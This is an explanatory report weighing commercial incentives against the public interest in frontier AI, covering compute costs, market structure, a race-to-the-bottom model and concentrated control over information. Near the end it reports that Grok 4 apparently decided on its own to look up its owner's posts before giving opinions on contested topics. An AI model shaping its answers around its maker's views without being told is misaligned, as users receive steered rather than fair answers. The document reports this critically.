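# Whether commercial incentives or the public interest drive frontier AI development

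## What the dispute is about and who takes part in it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies, mainly American, do most of this work. Most of them say they do it to benefit humanity. They also compete for customers, investors and staff, and some are now among the most valuable businesses in the world. The dispute is about how far commercial incentives and concentrated control shape frontier AI, and whether the public interest comes second.

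Some critics think that commercial pressure settles most decisions, whatever the founders intend. Others worry more about who controls what AI systems tell people and what outsiders can learn about those systems. Sceptics reply that both worries are overstated or premature. Some people inside and outside the companies believe that a firm can bind itself to a public purpose, while others want public ownership or control instead.

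*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, contrasts AI with nuclear energy, another technology with military uses. The US government built the first nuclear weapons, and private firms moved into civilian nuclear power about a decade later. With AI, private firms lead while researchers are still discovering the systems' capabilities and dangers, so market forces influence research priorities and which customers come first.

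### Why frontier AI costs so much

The main expense is compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Training passes enormous amounts of data through a model to set its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. More compute and data have consistently produced better models, so developers keep building larger ones. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the amount of AI computing a dollar buys has grown only about 1.5 times a year. Together, these rates imply that training costs grow a little over threefold a year, close to Epoch's estimate of 3.5 times. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, had estimated that costs were growing two to three times a year and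 expected the largest models to cost over a billion dollars by 2027.

Those figures understate the cost of developing a model. Before the final training run, which produces the released model, a company also pays for smaller-scale experiments, synthetic data (training material that other models generate) and models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on final runs. For two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they put the share at about 23% and 12%. A company that can see what worked for the leaders might skip much of this experimentation and catch up cheaply, but Denain and Wu find the evidence for this inconclusive, with only three companies to compare.

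By late 2026, developing frontier AI cost far more than an ordinary start-up or university could afford. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, according to Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026).

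The companies also commit years ahead to buying compute. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, presumably using a broader definition (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Investors have so far been willing to fund this. In November, Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest stock-market debut ever (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026).

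Not every frontier company is losing cash. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and attributes its $80 billion headline loss to an accounting revaluation. But a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments has to earn or raise that money, and this is the most obvious reason to suspect that money shapes its decisions.

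### The layers of the industry

CNAS divides the AI industry into infrastructure, foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) and applications. To see who holds power, it helps to split infrastructure into chips and cloud computing, and to add distribution, the channels through which AI products reach people.

| Layer | What it supplies | Main companies in late 2026 |
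|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors that train and run models | Nvidia; Google with Broadcom; TSMC, which manufactures for them |
| Cloud computing | Data centres and rented computing power | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle |
| Models | The trained systems themselves | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI; in China, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax |
| Applications | Products that people and businesses use | OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot |
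| Distribution | Phones, browsers, search engines, office software and social networks | Apple, Google, Microsoft, Meta |

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, had the most compute of any frontier developers in late 2025. Six leading Chinese developers together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Several Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

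Some companies work at nearly every layer. Google designs chips, rents out computing power, trains Gemini and can distribute it through its search engine and Android phones. Anthropic trains models and sells applications but depends on other firms for chips and data centres. Two of its suppliers, Google and Amazon, also invest in it and sell competing models. The biggest cloud companies were on course to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

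CNAS finds meaningful concentration in AI infrastructure and models. It warns that concentration could increase through vertical integration, in which one firm owns several layers of the AI supply chain, or circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products.

### Motive and concentration

People on all sides of the dispute tend to merge the question of what motivates decisions at frontier AI companies with the question of how few people make them.

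Whether commercial incentives drive AI development is a separate question from how many people control it. Suppose thirty laboratories of equal size each skip an extra month of testing before releasing a new model, because a rival would otherwise take their customers. Commercial incentives decide the matter, even though control is widely spread. If the only laboratory were instead a charity with a large endowment, its five trustees could decide on the extra month for everyone else as they thought best, and nobody would make money from the choice.

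The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one problem can worsen the other. Splitting a dominant laboratory into ten would spread control, but it might also give each one a stronger reason to skip the month of testing. CNAS sees a similar tension in national security. A single provider that became too big to fail could weaken the government's bargaining position, but a decentralised market would make it harder to control access to powerful AI and to agree on safety practices. The textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats the two problems separately. It classes corporate indifference, the acceptance of known risks when profits are at stake, as something that makes every other risk worse. Concentration of power is listed as a risk of its own, which can arise even if no AI system misbehaves.

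Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that the finances of Anthropic and OpenAI, rather than concern about safety, could be the real reason for a slowdown. Motive is hard to establish from outside, because a company that slows down to save money may look just like one that slows down out of caution. It is probably more useful to ask whether the company would have decided differently if its financial incentives had favored the opposite choice.

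Commercial incentives (reasons to act that come from revenue, investment, share value or competition) do not always work against safety, and their effect depends a good deal on who is paying. CNAS expects businesses and governments to be more cautious buyers than consumers, who often cannot judge the risks of what they use. When a company uses its best models internally, there is no outside customer to demand safety.

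Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies that the law requires to balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people they affect. Anthropic's purpose, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), begins with the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". OpenAI's company has had this legal form since 2025, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, formally controls it. Directors must balance these interests, but the requirement does not specify how much weight to give each one.

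### Three readings of the public interest

The public interest is, broadly, what serves the people AI affects, including those who are neither customers nor investors. This definition can be read in at least three ways, and people who agree on every fact about a company can still disagree because they read the definition differently.

On a total-welfare reading, a decision serves the public if its benefits, added up over everyone, outweigh its harms. On a democratic reading, it does so if the public could influence it beforehand and contest it afterwards. On a protective reading, it does so if it shields the people it would otherwise harm, or compensates them.

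Suppose a company launches a free AI tutor that gives each of fifty million students something worth $40 a year, or $2 billion in total. The tutor runs in a new data centre that needs new power lines, and the local utility charges two million households $100 a year each for them, or $200 million in total. The launch passes the total-welfare test because its benefits are ten times that cost, but it fails the protective test because households that may never use the tutor are paying for the lines. If the company paid for the lines itself, the launch would pass the protective test too. It could still fail the democratic test if the company and the utility agreed on the site in private and residents had no way to object.

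The households' $100 is an externality, a harm or benefit to people outside a transaction. Congress has been debating this cost, and in June 2026 a panel of the House of Representatives took up legislation to keep the expense of powering AI data centres off household bills, as Stan (2026) reported in *House votes on AI data centre energy costs bill*. Other externalities are harder to measure in money. If a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the harm falls on patients who never bought the model. Some externalities are benefits, as when one laboratory's published research saves its rivals the cost of repeating it.

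People can also disagree about how to interpret a company's decision not to launch a model. In April 2026, Anthropic said that its Mythos model had discovered a dangerous number of previously unknown software flaws, and withheld it from public release. Seen as a protective measure, the decision looks good because it spared the likely victims of attacks. But Anthropic was free to choose otherwise, and CNAS observes that companies' safeguards are discretionary in this way.

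None of these readings of "the public interest" is obviously right. Adding up welfare can justify heavy losses for a few people if enough others gain a little. A public vote can go against the minority who live next to a data centre. Strict protection for everyone who is made worse off could block projects that would do a great deal of good. When someone claims that a company serves or betrays the public interest, it helps to check which reading they are using.

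### Where the dispute is argued

In the United States, the dispute is most prominent in Congress. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and can subpoena companies and officials once they take control on 3 January 2027. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, track the inquiries members have promised into subjects including AI companies, chips, data centres and the industry's ties to the White House. The party argues that the rapid growth of AI demands action, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026). Many voters are also uneasy. In a March 2026 poll cited by CNAS, 57% of respondents thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, and 34% thought the opposite.

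State governments have moved faster in some respects. California and New York enacted laws regulating frontier AI developers in 2025. State attorneys general supervise charities, and those of California and Delaware used that authority when OpenAI reorganised.

Competition authorities, such as the US Federal Trade Commission, the European Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, look at mergers and at partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that an AI crash could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

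The UK Parliament took up the question in July 2023, when a House of Lords committee opened an inquiry into large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The committee heard from 41 expert witnesses. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, 2024), gave much attention to regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public serve the regulated firms instead. Capture can result from lobbying, but it can also happen without bad faith if officials who lack technical knowledge come to rely on a narrow group of industry advisers. The committee called the risk "real and growing" and noted that developers of open and closed models were each seeking rules that favoured them. It asked the government to make market competition an explicit aim of AI policy. Dissatisfied with the government's response, the committee called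 in May 2024 for more action on competition and copyright (UK Parliament, *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*).

The European Union has gone further than Britain in legislation. Its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable models. United Nations member states have set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on how to govern it, which lets countries without a frontier developer take part. Governments and companies also meet at the AI summits, first held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and since then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The summits produce declarations and voluntary commitments, while any binding law is made by the governments that attend.

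## The case that commercial pressure decides

Someone can hold this view without thinking that the people who run frontier companies are greedy or dishonest. The claim is that a business which has to keep raising money will, over time, make the choices that bring money in. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *Artificial Power*, set out a full version of it for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. As it applies to safety, the argument has four steps:

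1. Training frontier models costs more than most developers earn, so they need outside capital.
2. Investors supply that capital because they expect revenue to grow quickly.
3. Revenue grows fastest for a company that releases a better model before its rivals do.
4. Choices that delay a release therefore lose out, whatever the staff believe. Either managers overrule them, or the company loses ground to others whose managers did.

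### From the cost of training to the date of release

OpenAI fits the first step best, because investors had to cover the large gap that Stan reported between its 2025 spending and revenue. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2019 that the company had "no current plans to make revenue", which CNAS quotes to show how much has changed. By mid-2026 OpenAI had restructured and was preparing to list its shares, hoping for a valuation of $1 trillion.

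Google and Meta can pay for their AI work with advertising revenue, so they can probably wait longer for a profit than a start-up can. But AI Now Institute's *Too Big to Fail*, a chapter of the same report, argues that Microsoft, Google and Meta also need AI to be profitable, since they funded much of the boom themselves. Shareholders have already shown some impatience. Early in 2026, the big American cloud companies announced more spending on data centres than investors expected, and their share prices fell.

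Investors' expectations also limit companies that are still private. According to *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026), Reuters quoted OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, as saying that the company needed to stabilise its finances before listing, given how much computing power it had promised to buy. Microsoft also takes a fifth of OpenAI's revenue. When OpenAI filed its listing papers confidentially in June 2026, it said it might delay listing because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". It gave no examples, so this is weak evidence about safety in particular, but it does suggest that OpenAI expects public shareholders to narrow its choices.

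Revenue depends on release dates because a model can earn premium prices only briefly. According to CNAS, within a few months of a leading model's release, a more capable model usually appears, and so does a free open-weight model that roughly matches the leading one. The leading companies now release models within weeks or days of each other. If a model could command a high price for six months before a rival overtook it, an extra month of testing would cut that to five, assuming the rival's release date stayed the same.

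That sum overstates the loss in some cases. A business that has built its daily work around one AI company's products may not switch to a rival that released its model a month earlier. An AI company whose data centres are full also loses less by waiting, since it could not have served many more customers.

There is less direct evidence for the last step, that a company will decide against delay whatever the people inside it think. Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monoliths*, say that frontier companies face "real incentives to under-evaluate and under-report potential risks" so that they can release sooner. They offer no measurements of their own, and several of them work at Martian, a company that stands to gain if customers spread their queries over many models, as the paper recommends.

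Anthropic's share prospectus is stronger evidence, because the company stresses safety. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would not slow frontier development on its own and that any slowdown would have to cover the whole industry. It also said it would lose to rivals unless it succeeded in "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI. Both statements are close to the argument above. But companies write prospectuses to reassure investors, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in this one.

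The four steps show that companies face steady pressure to release early, but not that they always give in to it. Whether they do depends on how long a lead lasts, how patient the funders are and how much a bad release would harm the company itself.

### What "Artificial Power" adds

Brennan and her co-authors think that commercial incentives shaped frontier AI long before there were disputes over release dates. From about 2012, researchers found that they could greatly improve models by applying more data and computing power to existing methods. A few technology companies already owned most of the data and computers, and they moved quickly to hire the people who could use them. The AI Now Institute concludes that the way a few dominant firms did business "constituted" the field rather than just co-opting it. These firms controlled the resources that bigger models need, so they benefited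 from the belief that bigger models are better.

On this account, American AI companies pursued scale by choice. The report cites DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that came close to the best American systems with far less computing power. The American companies could have responded by building differently, but they kept seeking public investment and lighter regulation for larger data centres.

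The history is persuasive evidence of who gained from scale, but weaker evidence of what would have happened without commercial pressure. Larger models turned out to be better, so a public laboratory with enough money might well have built them too. The report acknowledges that many people believe DeepSeek trained its model partly on the outputs of OpenAI's. If so, R1 shows that followers can economise, but not that the leaders could have.

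Developers rent their computers from cloud companies, which earn money on every query whether or not the developer makes a profit. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that cloud companies therefore want demand for AI to grow under almost any circumstances. They control a scarce resource if models stay expensive to run, and they can sell more AI services at lower cost if models become cheap.

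Electricity customers may be less well protected. Utilities are building power plants and lines for data centres, but their contracts with large customers last only about two years on average and carry low minimum charges. If a data centre operator leaves, other customers pay for what the utility built. The chapter reports that customers in Georgia had six rate increases in under two years, which added 37% to household bills, and attributes the increases to demand from data centres. Utilities raise rates for other reasons too, so data centres may account for only part of that rise.

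In June 2025 the report called the AI boom a bubble and said that no profitable uses of AI exist "or are even on the horizon". This part of the report has dated badly, since a year later Anthropic was taking in more cash than it spent. The change partly weakens and partly supports the wider argument, because a company that can fund itself depends less on the next round of investors but also has a large income to protect.

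The AI Now Institute report's political conclusions go further than its evidence. Its final chapter says that AI companies have a built-in incentive to "hurt the interests of working people and families". An incentive to ignore a harm is different from an incentive to cause it. A company that gains by cutting a customer's wage bill may have an incentive to harm that customer's workers. But for most of the harms in this dispute, including accidents and misuse, the company only saves money by not preventing them and gains nothing when they happen.

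In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson survey a thousand years of technology and argue that new machines do not automatically enrich everyone, and that who benefits depends on who has the power to choose what gets built and how people use it. In *The Political Economy of Technology*, his review of the book for Project Syndicate, William Janeway likewise calls the distribution of technology's costs and benefits "a matter of social choice".

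Other economists accept much of the history but reject the lesson for AI. Gans argues in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?* that they are not. In *Book review*, Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, was not persuaded that anyone needs to steer innovation away from automation. Their disagreement with Acemoglu and Johnson is mostly about jobs and wages. Someone could agree with Gans and Smith on those questions and still think that companies spend too little on preventing accidents, because that claim rests on simpler economics.

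### Why a careful company still spends too little

A company that wants to make money will spend on safety as long as each extra dollar saves it at least a dollar, but it counts only the harm it would have to pay for. As an invented example, suppose a developer can buy safety work in blocks of $10 million, each preventing less harm than the one before, and that a tenth of any harm falls on the developer through lost customers and lawsuits. The other nine-tenths are an externality.

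| Safety spending | Harm it prevents in total | Part the developer would have paid |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | $200 million | $20 million |
| Second $10 million | $100 million | $10 million |
| Third $10 million | $50 million | $5 million |
| Fourth $10 million | $25 million | $2.5 million |
| Fifth $10 million | $12 million | $1.2 million |
| Sixth $10 million | $6 million | $0.6 million |

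The developer stops after the second block, which costs $10 million and saves it $10 million. If it counted everyone's losses, it would buy five blocks, since even the fifth prevents $12 million of harm. So it spends $20 million instead of $50 million, and people outside the company and its customers bear most of the $87 million of harm that another $30 million would have prevented. Nobody at the company has miscalculated or behaved recklessly. If the law made the developer pay for half of all harm instead of a tenth, it would buy four blocks even if its motives stayed the same.

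The gap between the damage a company causes and what it pays is likely to be widest for the worst disasters. A company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so one worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion of damage could cover at most a tenth of it. Once the damage exceeds the company's worth, a larger disaster costs the owners nothing extra.

In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers the risks to investors at great length but has little on the risks to everyone else, and he calls for a second prospectus to cover those. The imbalance probably reflects securities law more than Anthropic's priorities,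 because the law requires companies to tell investors what might cost them money. But that is roughly Chakravorti's point, since the law gives bystanders no similar right to a detailed account of the risks they face.

### A model of the race

Externalities can lead a single company to underspend on safety. Competition can have the same effect even when a disaster would hurt the developers as badly as everyone else. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of how this happens.

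In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

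A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all the teams have chosen the same *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*:

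- Its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and those wins are now riskier by *ε*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain from cutting further equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, safety settles at one half and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, safety settles at one fifth and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

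The authors also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. These are the chances of disaster that their formulas give when *μ* = 2:

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
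| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, and so does a higher *μ*, which means that skill counts for more than cutting corners. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

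Surprisingly, risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Once teams know their own capability, the weak ones take more risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts its precautions if the runner-up is close behind. Knowing everyone's capability is usually worse than knowing only one's own, although the order can reverse when skill and enmity are both low. Frontier companies publish scores on common benchmarks and can try each other's products, so they are probably closest to the last row of the table. The finding concerns knowledge of *capability*, so it is not an argument against requiring companies to disclose their safety practices.

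The model only partly supports the view that commercial pressure decides. Enmity, *e*, can represent the revenue a company loses when a rival develops powerful AI first, but it can equally represent distrust. A charity that thought its rivals would misuse powerful AI would have a high *e* and would cut corners just as a business would. The model covers rivalry in general, so taking the profit out of AI would help only to the extent that it reduced rivalry.

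Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing the number of AI teams by encouraging them to merge. This advice is awkward for critics such as the AI Now Institute, which regards the small number of companies as a large part of the problem.

The model has one race with one winner, whereas companies release models repeatedly, share the market and can learn from small failures. It includes no customers or government, and it assumes that precautions always slow a team down. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that some safety work makes a system function better, so developers would do it anyway, and proposed adding a regulator to the model. Enmity could also differ between teams, and capabilities could be partly known, as the paper mentions. The percentages are therefore useless as forecasts. The direction of each effect still holds, but only if safety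 and speed are in conflict.

### Two companies and a month of testing

A simpler example, again with illustrative numbers, shows what would have to change for companies to wait. Two companies have each finished a similar model, and together the models will earn $12 billion in profit. If both release at the same time, each earns $6 billion. If one tests for another month and the other does not, the early company earns $9 billion and the late one $3 billion. Skipping the extra month of testing costs a company $2 billion on average in repairs, refunds and lawsuits.

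| Profit in billions of dollars | B tests for a month | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests for a month** | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 3, B earns 7 |
| **A releases now** | A earns 7, B earns 3 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

A earns $1 billion more by releasing now, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both release and earn $4 billion each, although each would have earned $6 billion if both had waited. A manager at A who cares deeply about safety can hold the model back, but A would then earn $1 billion less and lose a good part of the market.

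The companies skip testing because being early is worth $3 billion and haste costs them only $2 billion. If each rushed release also did $5 billion of damage to outsiders and courts made the companies pay for it, haste would cost $7 billion and both would test. Any bill over $1 billion would be enough, because it would raise the cost of haste above $3 billion. Customers could have the same effect by preferring tested products, if that brought the value of being early below $2 billion.

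The companies could also agree to delay products. They compete repeatedly, which gives each a reason to keep its promise. However, such an agreement could look like collusion to competition authorities, which are wary of coordination between rivals. CNAS recommends that the US government tell companies explicitly which kinds of cooperation on safety it will allow.

### Whether customers, insurers and courts already make safety pay

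The main objection to the argument is that haste is already expensive. Businesses will not buy a model that leaks their data, insurers charge more for risky products, and courts award damages. If the objection is right, a company that wants to make money has to be careful, and commercial pressure works in the public's favour.

How far this holds depends on the customer. CNAS distinguishes four markets for AI, and its paper describes what each kind of buyer demands in the most detail among this report's sources. The paper is based on desk research and confidential interviews, so its claims about how companies behave are informed expectations rather than measurements.

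| Market | How the developer makes money | What raises demand for safety | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | Subscriptions and tailored products at higher prices | Regulation, legal risk, reputation, oversight by IT and security staff | Buyers cannot easily compare the safety of different models |
| Consumers | Advertising, small subscriptions, shopping links, sale of data | Worry about their own accounts and personal data | They know little about the risks and do not pay for harm to others |
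| Governments | Public contracts | Need for reliable systems, awareness of catastrophic risks | Officials may ask for weaker safeguards in military or police work |
| The developer itself | Better models, better-targeted advertising, trading or drug design | Fewer people have access, so misuse is harder | No outside buyer, little scrutiny, an assumption that the model will never get out |

The objection is strongest in the business market. A hospital or power company could face lawsuits and public anger if an AI system failed, so it has good reason to ask hard questions before buying. CNAS reports that industry insiders expect businesses to become the most lucrative customers, and it thinks developers might then compete to show that their models are reliable. Anthropic already earns most of its revenue from businesses. OpenAI depends more on consumers, but it has projected that businesses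 will supply about 40% of its revenue by 2030.

This complicates the use of Anthropic as a counterexample. If it turned out to be more careful than its rivals, its customers might be the reason, and supporters of the commercial view could fairly say they would have predicted this. Evidence against that view would have to come from cases where caution cost a company money it could not expect to get back.

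Even cautious buyers have trouble telling a safe model from a risky one. Developers publish "model cards" that describe a new model's abilities and test results, but these differ from company to company and are written mostly for technical readers. Independent evaluators write mainly for researchers. A business that wants a safer model may unknowingly buy a riskier one, or give up and buy nothing. As of spring 2026, only 18% of American businesses used AI for any function, according to Census Bureau surveys cited by CNAS.

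Even well-informed customers buy safety to protect themselves. A bank will pay to stop a model from leaking the bank's data, but it has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop another user from attacking a hospital. As in the spending example above, the price doesn't include harm to strangers. CNAS does expect some overlap, since work that makes a model more reliable for a bank can also make it safer for others.

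Safeguards against misuse also cost money every time a model runs. CNAS cites reports that these safeguards use 5% to 16% of the computing power that leading models need to answer queries. If a developer spends $1 billion on that computing power, the safeguards account for $50 million to $160 million. A developer in a crowded market may hesitate to pay this if its competitors do not.

Consumers put even less pressure on developers. Companies funded by advertising want as many users as possible for as long as possible, and people seldom read the terms of the online services they use. A person choosing an AI companion may care about privacy but have no way to judge whether the product is bad for vulnerable users. Still, companies do not always pursue a market that looks lucrative. OpenAI reportedly planned an "adult mode" for ChatGPT but shelved it indefinitely in March 2026.

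Governments can demand safety measures from one supplier that may become a standard for others. They can also press suppliers to loosen their safeguards. CNAS gives the example of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over safeguards on military and law-enforcement uses. A company that refuses such a request risks losing the contract.

Insurance does less to encourage careful AI development than it could. Insurers could offer careful developers lower premiums, as they do for drivers with clean records, but first they have to estimate how likely an accident is and who would pay. Some large insurers have found this so difficult that they are adding AI exclusions to their general liability policies. Specialist AI insurance exists, but the market is small. An exclusion may make a business that uses AI more careful, because the business bears the full risk, but it also removes the insurer, which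 would have had the expertise and motive to check the developer's work.

The courts may matter more. Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, probably does not protect companies whose AI systems write the content. Families have sued after people had long conversations with chatbots and then committed suicide or murder. But nobody yet knows how judges will divide responsibility between the company that trained a model, the company that built a product on it and the person who used it. A developer deciding on a release date this month has to guess whether it might owe damages years later, and how much.

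So the objection holds for harms that customers can see and would suffer themselves, but is weak for harms to outsiders. CNAS reaches a similar judgment. It describes "broken feedback loops" between buyers and developers and recommends mandatory disclosure, clearer liability and support for AI insurance to repair them. These proposals would be largely unnecessary if the market already made safety profitable.

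Customers do least to check a developer's use of its own models, and this use is growing in importance. Frontier companies already have their models write code for the next generation. If Anthropic is right that a company has to close this loop to survive, some of the most consequential decisions about AI will concern systems that no customer has bought. A company can use its best model for research months before selling it, and the competition that speeds up public releases also gives it a reason to start early. CNAS proposes extending disclosure to the government to cover these internal uses.

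## The case that concentrated control over information is the greater danger

A frontier laboratory with no investors could still decide what its assistant tells millions of people. Some critics think this power matters more than the profit motive, and they would worry about it even if charities ran every laboratory.

Control over information takes three forms. A company controls what its assistant tells people, because it trains the model and writes the hidden instructions that shape its answers. It controls much of what outsiders know about the model, because it chooses which test results, accidents and training data to disclose. The largest companies also have growing control over the data and writing that go into models, because they collect other people's work on too large a scale for any single author or newspaper to bargain over.

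A company can behave well in one respect and badly in another. It might publish every detail of a model it had trained to favour its owner's politics, or disclose nothing about a model that answered everyone fairly.

### Who makes the case and what they sell

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI and Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has argued since 2023 that people will eventually get most of their information through AI assistants. He thinks democracy and cultural diversity will suffer if a few companies run those assistants, and he considers this a more serious danger than AI escaping human control. While he was making this argument, Meta was giving away its Llama models and stood to gain if free models weakened its rivals. LeCun has since founded AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to large language models, so he would still benefit if the current leaders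 lost their dominance.

Andy Konwinski made a related argument in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026). He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. But he objects that fear of misuse has led people to accept a "permissioned frontier", where a handful of companies decide who may do advanced research and which parts of the technology the rest of society can see. He thinks safety depends on error correction, which works best when many capable people can look for mistakes. He wants governments, philanthropists and companies to fund a shared research institution with frontier-scale compute, though he concedes that it could not match the largest laboratories' budgets. Konwinski co-founded the data company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, and he invests in start-ups founded by researchers, all of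 which do better if nobody can shut them out of the best models.

OpenAI's Sam Altman said in August 2026 that he feared a future in which a few companies or people controlled AI and nobody else had a say. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* that Altman also said people frightened by the dangers of AI might give up too much liberty for safety. Wheatley took this as a dig at Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, and wants stronger regulation. OpenAI released two open-weight models in 2025 but keeps its most powerful ones closed, so Altman already holds the kind of power he is warning about.

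These interests are a reason to check the argument, but they don't refute it. The three men also rank the risks differently. LeCun puts control over information above other AI risks, Konwinski calls the distribution of power "just as important" as misuse, and Altman says he also worries about losing control of AI.

### Steering on purpose

An AI assistant can mislead people because someone wants it to, because its maker profits from certain kinds of answers, or because it is wrong. Critics often don't distinguish these causes, although a rule against propaganda wouldn't stop an assistant from giving voters an out-of-date deadline.

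The best-known case of steering involves Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI). In May 2025 it began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa during conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla recount in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, and began publishing those instructions. That July, users noticed that the new Grok 4 searched for Musk's own posts before answering questions on contested subjects. xAI said that nobody had told the model to do this, and that it had inferred, when asked for an opinion, that it should find out what its maker thought.

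Someone at xAI evidently meant to change Grok's answers in May. If the company's account is right, Grok's behaviour in July was an accident, but it had much the same effect as an order from the owner would have had.

Konwinski's essay describes a subtler case, in which Anthropic had a policy that could silently degrade some answers when a user seemed to be using its model to train a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected to changing the model's behaviour without telling users. The company had a commercial reason to protect its work from copying, but it could have done so openly by refusing the request.

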